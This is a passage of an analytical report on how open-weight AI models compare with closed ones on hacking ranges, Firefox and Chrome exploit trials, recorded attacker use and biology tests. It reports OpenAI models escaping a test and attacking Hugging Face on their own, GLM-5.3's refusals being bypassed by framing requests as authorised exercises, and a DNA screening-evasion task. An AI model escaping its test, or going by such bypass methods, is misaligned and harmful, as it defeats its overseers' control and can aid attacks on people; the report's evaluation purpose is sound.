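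In October 2026, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, the model used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, set up alternative connections when it needed them and worked across several machines. It also wrote and repaired its own scripts for extracting data. The "cheated" in the headline refers to memorised code in separate tests, which should help less in private scenarios built from scratch.

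Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates for the closed models, 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. These can't be compared directly with GLM-5.3's 3 of 13, which counts a scenario as completed even if the model succeeded only once in many attempts. GLM-5.3's average over all 13 scenarios was at most 23%, which would require success on every attempt at those three. If it succeeded on only one of five attempts at each, its average was under 5%. GLM-5.3 was therefore behind GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly by a lot, provided that Irregular used the same scenarios and weighted them equally.

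However, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both did better than an earlier trigger model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which completed no scenario from start to finish in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*. Irregular limited GPT-5.3-Codex to 1,000 tool calls per run, and it later rated the older GPT-5.2 above GLM-5.2 on the same suite, so the set-up may partly explain GPT-5.3-Codex's failure to complete any scenario.

### Tests by Vals and Booz Allen

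Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested models on two simulated company networks, according to a Mediafax article relaying a WIRED report from November 2026. In the first, the model has to break into a corporate network through a public website. In the second, it has to compromise one company to gain access to another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a cyber model available only to approved customers, met about 81% of the objectives. A DeepSeek model met 73%, the closest an open-weight model has come to a closed one.

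In the harder second scenario, an attack that crossed from one company to another, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek met 21 (68%). The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the overall scores as averages over the two tests. If both tests count equally, the OpenAI model must have scored about 75% in the first scenario, an attack on a single company, and DeepSeek about 78%. DeepSeek's overall score would then be close to the OpenAI model's because DeepSeek was level or slightly ahead in the first scenario.

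Even the 19-point gap in the second scenario is uncertain. The margin of error would be about 20 points if the 31 objectives were independent, but they are unlikely to be, because a model that can't enter the second company presumably misses every objective inside it. One obstacle could therefore account for all six objectives that separate the models. Mediafax doesn't report the number of runs, which would help show whether DeepSeek met the same obstacle every time.

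Neither outlet names the DeepSeek version, so its release date is unknown and the lag in months can't be calculated. On a separate cyber leaderboard, Vals AI lists V4.1 Flash, an August version of V4 Pro and a July version of V4 Flash, with average costs of $0.11 to $0.59 per test. Still, some DeepSeek model came much closer to a restricted model on these networks than V4 Pro had come to its closed rivals on The Last Ones.

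A run cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. An attacker could make between 6 and 23 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one with the OpenAI model. The extra attempts would help most against a target that doesn't notice failed intrusions. Vals's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, pointed out that defenders pay the same lower price when they test their own networks.

The consultancy Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index combines a test of finding flaws with an attack in which the model must gain administrator control of a Windows network. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, read the charts as showing that Mythos and GPT-6 Astra succeeded reliably at the attack and three other models, including GLM-5.2, occasionally. GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's scenarios, so Booz Allen's network is probably an easier target. Sanabria criticised the lack of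 cost figures and assumed that no one was defending the network. The index adds little to the other evidence on open-weight models.

### Zero Energy

By the autumn of 2026, The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, had become too easy for the best closed models. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both consistently take it over, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

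AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a company network whose design went through a security review. Its main change from The Last Ones is that it has no intentional path to compromise. Solving The Last Ones shows that a model can find and follow a planted route, while Zero Energy also tests whether the model can discover a route that the designers don't know about.

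Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate systems, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and automated software that detects and blocks attacks on individual machines. The model starts with network access but no login. It has to recover the stored form of the administrator's password for the research systems, which an attacker can often use in place of the password.

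On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The sample is small, but 12 successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate above about 73%, using the same statistical method as before.

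The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than half the time and cost of GPT-6 Astra's. The median run for GPT-6 Astra, one generation earlier, took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

A mistake in the network's set-up made the test easier than AISI intended. The models could disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise", so the result is little evidence of whether the models could have entered from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

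The objection that ranges have no defenders still partly applies to Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, it has automated protection that can block an attack on a machine. But Help Net Security reports that no security team watched the network and that no person or AI system responded to incidents. Alerts therefore did not hinder the model unless the software also blocked the attack. A company with round-the-clock monitoring would have plenty of time to notice 15 hours of experiments on protected servers, though many companies have no such monitoring.

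AISI also made the simulated company easier to attack than a well-run real one by switching off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, which didn't work well in the simulation, and by using security updates from before September 2026. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. These differences from a real company could help or hinder an attacker. Old systems often give attackers an easy way in, while cloud services would require different techniques.

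The published test covered only three closed models, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with their cyber safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 would almost certainly fail Zero Energy, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it despite solving The Last Ones far more reliably than K3. GLM-5.3 and the DeepSeek model that Vals tested are harder to judge, because neither has a published result on The Last Ones.

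Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, estimated that open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's would probably appear during 2027, citing a lag of four to six months, Help Net Security reports. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would end between January and March 2027. The seven-month gap that AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones would instead end in April. Both dates depend on open-weight developers reproducing the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra as quickly as they reproduced earlier, smaller improvements.

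## Trials on real software and recorded misuse

Simulated networks have no customers and no vendor working to repair them, so researchers have also tested open-weight models on software that millions of people run, whose flaws nobody planted. Separately, threat analysts have caught attackers using such models. The trials include recent models with impressive results, while the recorded attacks mostly involve DeepSeek models doing fairly routine work.

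### Epoch's attacks on Firefox

When Mozilla repairs a security flaw in Firefox, it publishes the repaired source code before shipping the new version and describes the change as an ordinary improvement. Anyone who recognises the change as a security repair can work backwards to the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. Security researchers call this period the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take a lot of time and expertise.

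*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Success meant building a webpage that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. A criminal could use the same access to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in.

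*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the model had little human help. It received the Firefox version, a few simple tools and information public by the release date. Its one opening instruction was to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release. The model then worked out which changes were security fixes, chose which flaws to exploit and built the attack. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest took about 12.

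Each Firefox version cost about $1,000 to attack, excluding preparation. Epoch spent over $100,000 on Firefox altogether, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of this, but probably less than Epoch did, because an attacker doesn't need to recreate what was public on past release dates.

Six successes out of six is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the six versions are minor updates to the other three. If all six were independent targets, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate would have a lower limit of 54%. With only three independent targets, the lower limit is 29%.

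The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a flaw unrelated to the patch gap. The published fix led the model to a flaw that gave it limited control inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the user's files. To get past them, it used a second, unpublished flaw, which it found again in every attempt. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The study is therefore good evidence that GLM-5.3 can combine flaws and find a missing one for itself, but weaker evidence that the method would work on version 159.0 or later.

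Epoch spent about another $100,000 on the same kind of attack against Chrome and got no comparable result. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from such attacks, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, the failed effort cost about a hundred times as much as one Firefox attack, so the Firefox result doesn't carry over to every browser.

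Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the closed model Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. GLM-5.3's six out of six doesn't show it was better, because Anthropic measured success per patch, while GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes waiting for a release. If a model can exploit 44% of patches and five are waiting, the chance that it can exploit at least one is about 95%, assuming the patches are independent. GLM-5.3's test was easier in that respect but harder in another, because the model also had to reach the user's files.

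In Anthropic's study, Mythos Preview also built 8 full attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. Epoch has not tried this with open-weight models. If those models could do it too, keeping source code private would protect vendors much less.

A Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (November 2026) said that several generations of frontier models had already helped to harden Firefox. OpenAI's restricted model then found 81 more flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, so the flaw that GLM-5.3 kept finding was evidently one of many.

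Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, explains that Mozilla wants to stagger fixes to different layers of Firefox's defences, so that an attacker who deduces one flaw has fewer clues to the next. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but updates to router firmware and phone operating systems often take weeks or months to reach users.

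### Anthropic's expert-led trials

A month before Epoch's study, Anthropic researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown software flaws. Kumari reports that in one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine, which runs web-page code, and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer. Other work turned up exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for network devices. In a separate trial, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome, and the model turned them into a working exploit.

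| Trial | Starting point | Human time | Model time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, Firefox, GLM-5.3 | Public fixes, not yet shipped | One instruction, after set-up | 12 to 48 hours | About $1,000 per version |
| Anthropic, a browser, GLM-5.3 | No known flaw | Under an hour | About a day | No figure |
| Anthropic, Chrome, GLM-5.3-Flash | Two known flaws | 20 minutes | 8 hours | $20.40 |

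The human time in Anthropic's trials was a professional's, and a beginner's time is not equivalent. A professional knows which component to attack and can tell a real finding from a mistaken one. Measuring what GLM-5.3 added would require a comparison with the same researcher working alone, or with a novice using the model. A single successful session shows that the model can do most of the work of finding and exploiting an unknown browser flaw, but its success rate is unknown without a count of the failed sessions.

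Epoch's $100,000 attempt on Chrome failed even though it used a larger model than the one that produced the $20 exploit. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's researcher gave the model two suitable flaws, while Epoch's model had to pick suitable fixes from the published code and get all the way to a user's files on a current version of Chrome. If so, much of the difficulty lies in selecting flaws that work together, which the person did in Anthropic's trial.

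GLM-5.3-Flash is smaller only by comparison. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would not fit on an ordinary computer. But an attacker wouldn't need to own the hardware, since the work would cost $20.40 at Z.ai's own prices.

An attacker needs the model to cooperate, but GLM-5.3's refusals were easy to bypass. In Anthropic's tests, it refused a plainly malicious request. When the researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise, it complied 64% of the time, and a slightly more technical trick raised this to 92%. A version with the refusal behaviour erased complied every time, and other developers had published such versions within days of the launch. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models resisted the same techniques. Epoch also described its task to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, and neither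 Z.ai nor any other provider blocked it.

### Lebovic's penetration scenarios

A penetration test is an attack that an organisation commissions on its own systems to find weaknesses. The researcher Noah Lebovic built ten penetration-test scenarios from flaws that he and his colleagues had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. None of the flaws is public. A model gets up to 25 million tokens and earns a perfect score only if it finds and exploits the flaw without help.

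Lebovic (2026) writes in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, did better overall than Claude Opus 4.6. "Distilled" refers to the accusation that Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones. Lebovic offers the result as a counterexample to the idea that an imitation should be no better than the original.

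Lebovic published his ten-scenario test on 24 April, a few weeks after GLM-5.1 came out and about two months after Opus 4.6. His scenarios suggest a shorter lag than AISI's task suite, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 after four months. Ten scenarios are a small sample, though, and Lebovic warns that they don't represent the models' full abilities. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM-5.1.

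Vincenzo Iozzo's *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* gives the result some independent support. In its bug-finding trial, GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. Other open-weight models trailed on the harder targets, but a good harness (scaffold) closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 outperformed GLM-5 despite sharing its base model, so Iozzo concluded that later training matters more than architecture. Z.ai's account of the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 fits this conclusion.

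DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 on its own but did well on different scenarios. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) took the better of the two models' scores on each scenario and found that the combined score matched Opus 4.7's.

Some of that gain could come from having two attempts. A model that solves a scenario half the time will solve it 75% of the time if it keeps the better of two independent runs. Running GLM-5.1 twice would have shown how much the second model added. Lebovic defends the comparison on cost, since one full run of V4 Pro cost $3.57 and one of Opus 4.7 cost $129.24. That is reasonable for judging what an attacker on a fixed budget could achieve, but it doesn't make the two open-weight models as skilled as Opus 4.7.

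### AISLE's re-test of the Mythos findings

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showcased several old software flaws that the model had found. AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing such flaws, disputed that this work requires a restricted model. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE extracted the relevant code and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight.

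All eight models spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. The smallest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Results differed on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. The larger gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole chain of reasoning and proposed essentially the real fix, while Alibaba's Qwen3 32B judged the code sound.

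In this trial, people chose the function and explained where its input came from, so the model only had to judge a short passage of code. One commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* likened this to telling a needle from a single straw, rather than finding one in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* also objects that the models had detailed context and hints.

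The objection got stronger when AISLE gave the models the repaired FreeBSD function. Six models made three attempts each, and 12 of the 18 attempts reported a flaw that was no longer there. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in all three of its attempts. All 18 attempts on the unrepaired version had found the flaw, but a model that flags nearly all code as dangerous would do the same.

False alarms become a serious problem when a model searches a whole program. If one of a program's 10,000 functions has a serious flaw, a model that never misses a flaw but wrongly flags 1% of safe functions would raise about 100 false alarms along with the real one. At the 67% false-alarm rate in AISLE's test, it would raise about 6,700. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the test used repaired functions, which look a lot like the flawed originals.

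AISLE responded with a tool that runs small models across a whole codebase without a person choosing the passages. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool detected the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model, and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. An independent check, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the tool with two open-weight models on the roughly 50 files in the subsystem that contains the flaw. Both models appeared to miss it at first, but a second run made that result less clear. Limiting the search to that subsystem also gave the models a hint, though a much smaller one than giving them the flawed function.

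Even taken at face value, AISLE's results concern finding flaws rather than building the finished attacks that had worried Anthropic most. The models it tested could explain in general terms how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none came up with the step Fort considers the creative part of Mythos Preview's exploit. Fort says the experiment doesn't show open models discovering and weaponising the flaw from start to finish. AISLE also has a commercial reason to argue that the system around a model matters more than the model. Its evidence supports the narrower claim that cheap open-weight models can do much of the analysis once something else has narrowed the search.

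### Attackers caught using open-weight models

Analysts have documented real attackers using DeepSeek. Three of the cases below come from the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, as reported in The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. The fourth comes from the American security company Palo Alto Networks and is described in Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili*.

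| Attacker | What the model did | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Grimfengxi, linked to the Chinese government | Wrote exploit code | DeepSeek |
| Huapi, linked to the Chinese government | Helped attack a Taiwanese company's email system | A Chinese model, probably DeepSeek |
| Teleboyi, linked to the Chinese government | Collected 1,000 internet addresses and mapped a company's domains | DeepSeek |
| A Chinese cybercriminal | Chose targets and tried existing exploits on them | DeepSeek, run by an autonomous agent |

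TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from the hackers, so these are confirmed uses. In the three state-linked cases, experienced people used a model for specific steps in operations they already knew how to carry out. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, says Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has few guardrails. He says they also want Western models, but getting past the safeguards takes more work. If he is right, safeguards on closed models divert some misuse, though part of it moves to open-weight models.

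The criminal's agent came closest to an autonomous attack. It took instructions through a Telegram channel, found 84 servers running a particular program, downloaded an exploit and tried it. When that failed, it picked a different program and failed again. Palo Alto Networks was still struck by the agent's speed, because it did in minutes what would normally take a person many hours. The case is weak evidence of harm, but stronger evidence that criminals will hand a whole operation to an open-weight model.

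TeamT5 also says that state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating routine work to AI. Changes in the groups' orders or staffing, or in TeamT5's ability to notice attacks, could also have contributed to that increase. The analysts can't always identify the model, and some Chinese hackers used ChatGPT, so only part of any increase could be due to DeepSeek.

ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes HONESTCUE, malware that uses Google's closed Gemini model to write part of its code. Google's analysts had not linked it to any campaign and believed that one person or a small group was testing it. They also found criminals selling jailbroken public models as custom-built hacking tools, so a tool's advertising is poor evidence of which model it uses.

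Open-weight model files can also carry malware. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that five supposedly uncensored models on Hugging Face contained malicious code that could infect the computers of people who ran them. The victims were people seeking a model without refusals, and the attack did not rely on the models' hacking ability. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November, although automated downloads may have inflated that count. The downloads suggest some demand for such models, some of which had "cyber" in their names.

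### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Much of the public record of AI misuse comes from developers who monitor their own services. Google saw hackers using Gemini to research targets in Pakistan and Ukraine and disabled the assets involved. Anthropic disrupted an AI-run espionage campaign, published an account of it, and built better classifiers to flag similar activity. Developers have no such record of how people use downloaded models, and a hosting company's logs help only if someone there checks them.

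Investigators can sometimes recover the prompts that attackers typed. Cisco's security group Talos did so from logs on the attackers' computers, according to Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*. That analysis covers cloud-based tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. A locally run model could leave similar logs, but investigators would first need access to the machine. The exploit code that a victim recovers usually doesn't show which model wrote it, so even a major case may be impossible to classify. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal operation that would be important evidence about open-weight models if investigators could tie its agents to one.

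If investigators are much less likely to identify open-weight models than closed ones, a short list of open-weight incidents is compatible with a lot of undetected use. Suppose, for illustration, that they identify the model in half of attacks that use a closed model, with the help of the developer's logs, but in only one in twenty attacks that use a locally run model. The chance that none of twenty attacks would be traced to its model is then about 36% for locally run models and about one in a million for closed models.

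The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much depends on the developer. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) calls it the first publicly documented cyberattack that an autonomous AI ran from start to finish. The attackers were closed OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself before OpenAI contacted it. If GLM-5.2 had carried out the same attack from a rented server, no developer would have been in a position to contact Hugging Face, which might still not know which model was responsible.

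Recorded misuse also lags behind the models. TeamT5 had seen no incidents involving Kimi K3 and believed the model was too expensive for hackers to run. Cost may not deter hackers for long, since GLM-5.3-Flash built its Chrome exploit for about $20.

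## Biology knowledge and laboratory-protocol tests

Much of the public evidence on biology comes from written tests of whether a model knows what a skilled laboratory worker knows, whereas evaluators can test hacking by letting a model attack a copy of Firefox. A high score on the biology tests suggests that a lack of knowledge would no longer hold back someone using the model, though other obstacles might.

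### What the tests ask

Some of these tests resemble ordinary exams. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers laboratory protocols, biological sequences and research tools. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry.

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style questions measure recall but miss troubleshooting, a major part of laboratory work. VCT asks about practical problems in virology experiments, including tacit knowledge usually gained through hands-on experience. It excludes overtly hazardous material. A good score suggests that a model could help with a failed experiment as an experienced colleague would.

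SecureBio has since built three tests, two of which follow the same pattern. The table describes the text-only versions that have recent scores for open-weight models.

| Test | What it covers | Questions | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting in virology | 107 | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Troubleshooting with pathogens of high misuse concern | 100 | 31% |
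| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Routine laboratory methods | 200 | 33% |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | Advanced research problems, answered in free text | 96 | 14% |

WCB answers are marked against a rubric. The other three tests list several statements for each question, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. A random selection is therefore right one time in 16 when there are four statements and one time in 1,024 when there are ten.

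This rule also turns modest differences in knowledge into large differences in score. If each question has six statements and errors on them are independent, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly will get about 22% of questions right, while someone who judges 90% correctly will get about 53%. A score of 22% may therefore greatly understate an expert's knowledge.

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), even with internet access and questions in their own sub-areas. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions matched to their specialties.

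### Scores of the open-weight models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on the four SecureBio tests. One of the models is Beam, which the American company released in November as its first open-weight model. Each model took each test three times, without tools. In the table, "under" and "at most" mark limits implied by the published rankings.

| Model | VCT, text only | HPCT | MBCT | WCB |
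|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 60% | 59.3% | 47.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | under 52% | 60% | 59% | 43.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | 60.7% | at most 52.3% | under 43.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | under 52% | under 60% | at most 52.3% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | under 60% | at most 52.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | under 52% | 60% | at most 52.3% | under 43.4% |
| Beam | 52% | 61% | 48.5% | 37.9% |

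Open-weight models now commonly beat the expert reference on written biology tests. All 13 models did so on both HPCT, where the lowest model score was 48.3%, and MBCT, where the lowest was 43.2%.

The ranking of the models is much less certain. Beam came first on HPCT, but five models finished within one percentage point, or one question, of each other. GLM-5.2 led Kimi K3 by about six questions on VCT but trailed it by at least seven points on MBCT. The case for first place overall is strongest for Kimi K3, because it led the two tests with the widest gaps at the top.

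GLM-5.3 did no better than GLM-5.2 on VCT and probably did worse. The extra training that sharply raised GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score evidently brought no comparable gain in virology, so how quickly open-weight models caught up on hacking is a poor guide to their progress in biology.

Some features of the set-up could have distorted the scores. Reflection AI counted a refusal as a wrong answer on VCT, HPCT and MBCT, which would lower the score of a model that could have answered correctly. It cut off answers at about 65,000 tokens and gave no credit for incomplete ones. On WCB, three of the models being compared (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) voted on whether each answer was correct. The reference answers and the majority vote limit any bias, but outside models would have been better judges.

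### Comparison with closed models

Reflection AI tested no closed models. The nearest comparison is a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April 2026 with OpenAI's biology filter switched off.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight score | Main difference between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | Different testers |
| WCB | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | Different testers and graders |
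| HPCT | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) | Reflection AI used a later release of the test |
| VCT | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | GPT-5.5 also answered questions with images |

The VCT row can't support a ranking, because Reflection AI left out every question that requires images, which is 172 of the 279 in the current version. Picking the best of 13 open-weight models for each row also slightly overstates their performance, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance.

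The MBCT and WCB comparisons are better. Kimi K3 scored about three points above GPT-5.5 on MBCT, which tests routine laboratory methods, and about five points below it on WCB, which tests rare expert knowledge. Five points on WCB is about five questions, and a different set of 96 equally difficult questions could easily move a score by that much. SecureBio's margins for GPT-5.5's scores are less than one point, which is only wide enough to cover variation between repeated runs on the same questions. Kimi K3 was therefore roughly level with GPT-5.5 on these two tests. Its weights were due for release less than four months after SecureBio's test.

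GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on WCB, with 56.2% on the questions it answered, but it refused about 16% of all questions. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would lower its score to about 47%, almost exactly Kimi K3's. Comparing scores calculated this way would make open-weight models seem to have caught up sooner than they really have, because GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the questions it answered.

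Claude Opus 4 is harder to assess, and more important because it was the first trigger model for biology. SecureBio reports that it refused more than half of MBCT and over 90% of HPCT, and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. On a test of 100 questions, a refusal rate over 90% leaves fewer than ten answers per run, and the margin of error on ten answers is about 30 points either way. Opus 4 also presumably refused the most sensitive questions, so the ones it answered aren't a representative sample. HPCT therefore can't show when an open-weight model matched Opus 4.

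The o3 result from the same spring is a more useful comparison. Several open-weight models now score between 50% and 56% on the text-only part of VCT, against o3's 43.8% on the full test. Experts averaged 21.1% on the text questions and 22.1% on the full test, so the two seem about equally hard for people. Models may find images harder than people do, which would lower o3's score relative to the text-only scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 52%, had probably passed o3 by the time its weights came out, about a year after o3's release. An earlier open-weight model could have done so sooner.

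### Planning and design on a computer

Short-answer questions don't show whether a model can complete a long task. SecureBio's ABC-Bench gives models software tools and biosecurity-relevant tasks to do on a computer. Reflection AI ran two of these tasks, each with ten problems and three attempts per problem. Fragment Design is a DNA design exercise. Screening Evasion tests whether a model could get an order past the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences.

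Scores on Fragment Design are close to the maximum. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 1T, another open-weight model, passed on every completed attempt, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten problems at least once. Screening Evasion was harder. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%, and Beam averaged 27.9%.

Beam's scores vary widely between attempts. Taking its best attempt at each problem raises its score to 51.6%, fifth among the 13 models. The higher score applies to a user who can tell a good design from a bad one. A novice can't, so their results would be closer to the average. Hacking is different because an attacker can try each exploit and see which one works.

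Neither task involved ordering DNA or laboratory work. Reflection AI warns that a high Screening Evasion score doesn't show that a commercial supplier would accept the order or that later steps would succeed. A jury of models graded that task, and its ten problems are too few to conclude much about other sequences.

The first task in ABLE, another SecureBio test, asks for a detailed, long-form plan for a dual-use protein-design project (one that could serve both good and harmful ends), and eight further tasks cover carrying it out. Reflection AI's comparison of open-weight models doesn't include ABLE, but GPT-5.5's results on it show that a model can refuse a request and still partly fulfill it. The model declined the planning task in every run, then often researched an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. On Screening Evasion, it refused 23% of attempts at least in part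 but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. Counting such responses as full refusals makes a closed model look safer than it is.

### Tests of willingness

Other tests measure whether a model will answer sensitive questions. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a private set of sensitive biological queries. Graders recorded how often each model fully complied and what percentage of the relevant keywords its answers contained. GLM-5.2 complied more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

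These results don't measure ability, because CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. An answer that mentions every expected term but gets the science wrong could score as well as an accurate one. A fluent model that never refused could rank as the most dangerous even if it knew almost nothing.

CAISI's assessment comes closest to testing biology ability with its general science benchmarks, which also cover physics and chemistry. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%, with standard errors of about three points. On GPQA, a graduate-level question set, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, and all five models compared scored between 90.4% and 95.5%. Neither benchmark tests laboratory troubleshooting.

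The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The article relays a TechCrunch report. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. The Next Web gives no separate biology score, so the "few months" estimate could reflect one domain more than the other. It still fits Reflection AI's results, in which GLM-5.2 was among the best open-weight models on the two tests closest to dangerous pathogens.

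SaferAI found no refusals, which seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive queries less often than its Chinese rivals. The results probably differ because the requests did. A model has more reason to decline a query chosen for its sensitivity than a dual-use task, which can look like ordinary research. Similarly, in CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 refused malicious requests but helped with exploit development when no malicious purpose was mentioned.

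BioTIER, another SecureBio test, has 398 high-risk biological requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. In Reflection AI's results, Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten models, which include every Chinese model in the comparison, refused more than 35.9%. All 13 models, including the three that refused the most high-risk requests, answered at least 97% of the harmless ones.

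Policymakers can use the differences in refusals to see which developers tried to limit misuse. These differences matter much less for a determined user, who can remove the refusals from any of the 13 models. The knowledge scores are a better guide to what such a user could learn from a model.

### Saturation and hands-on work

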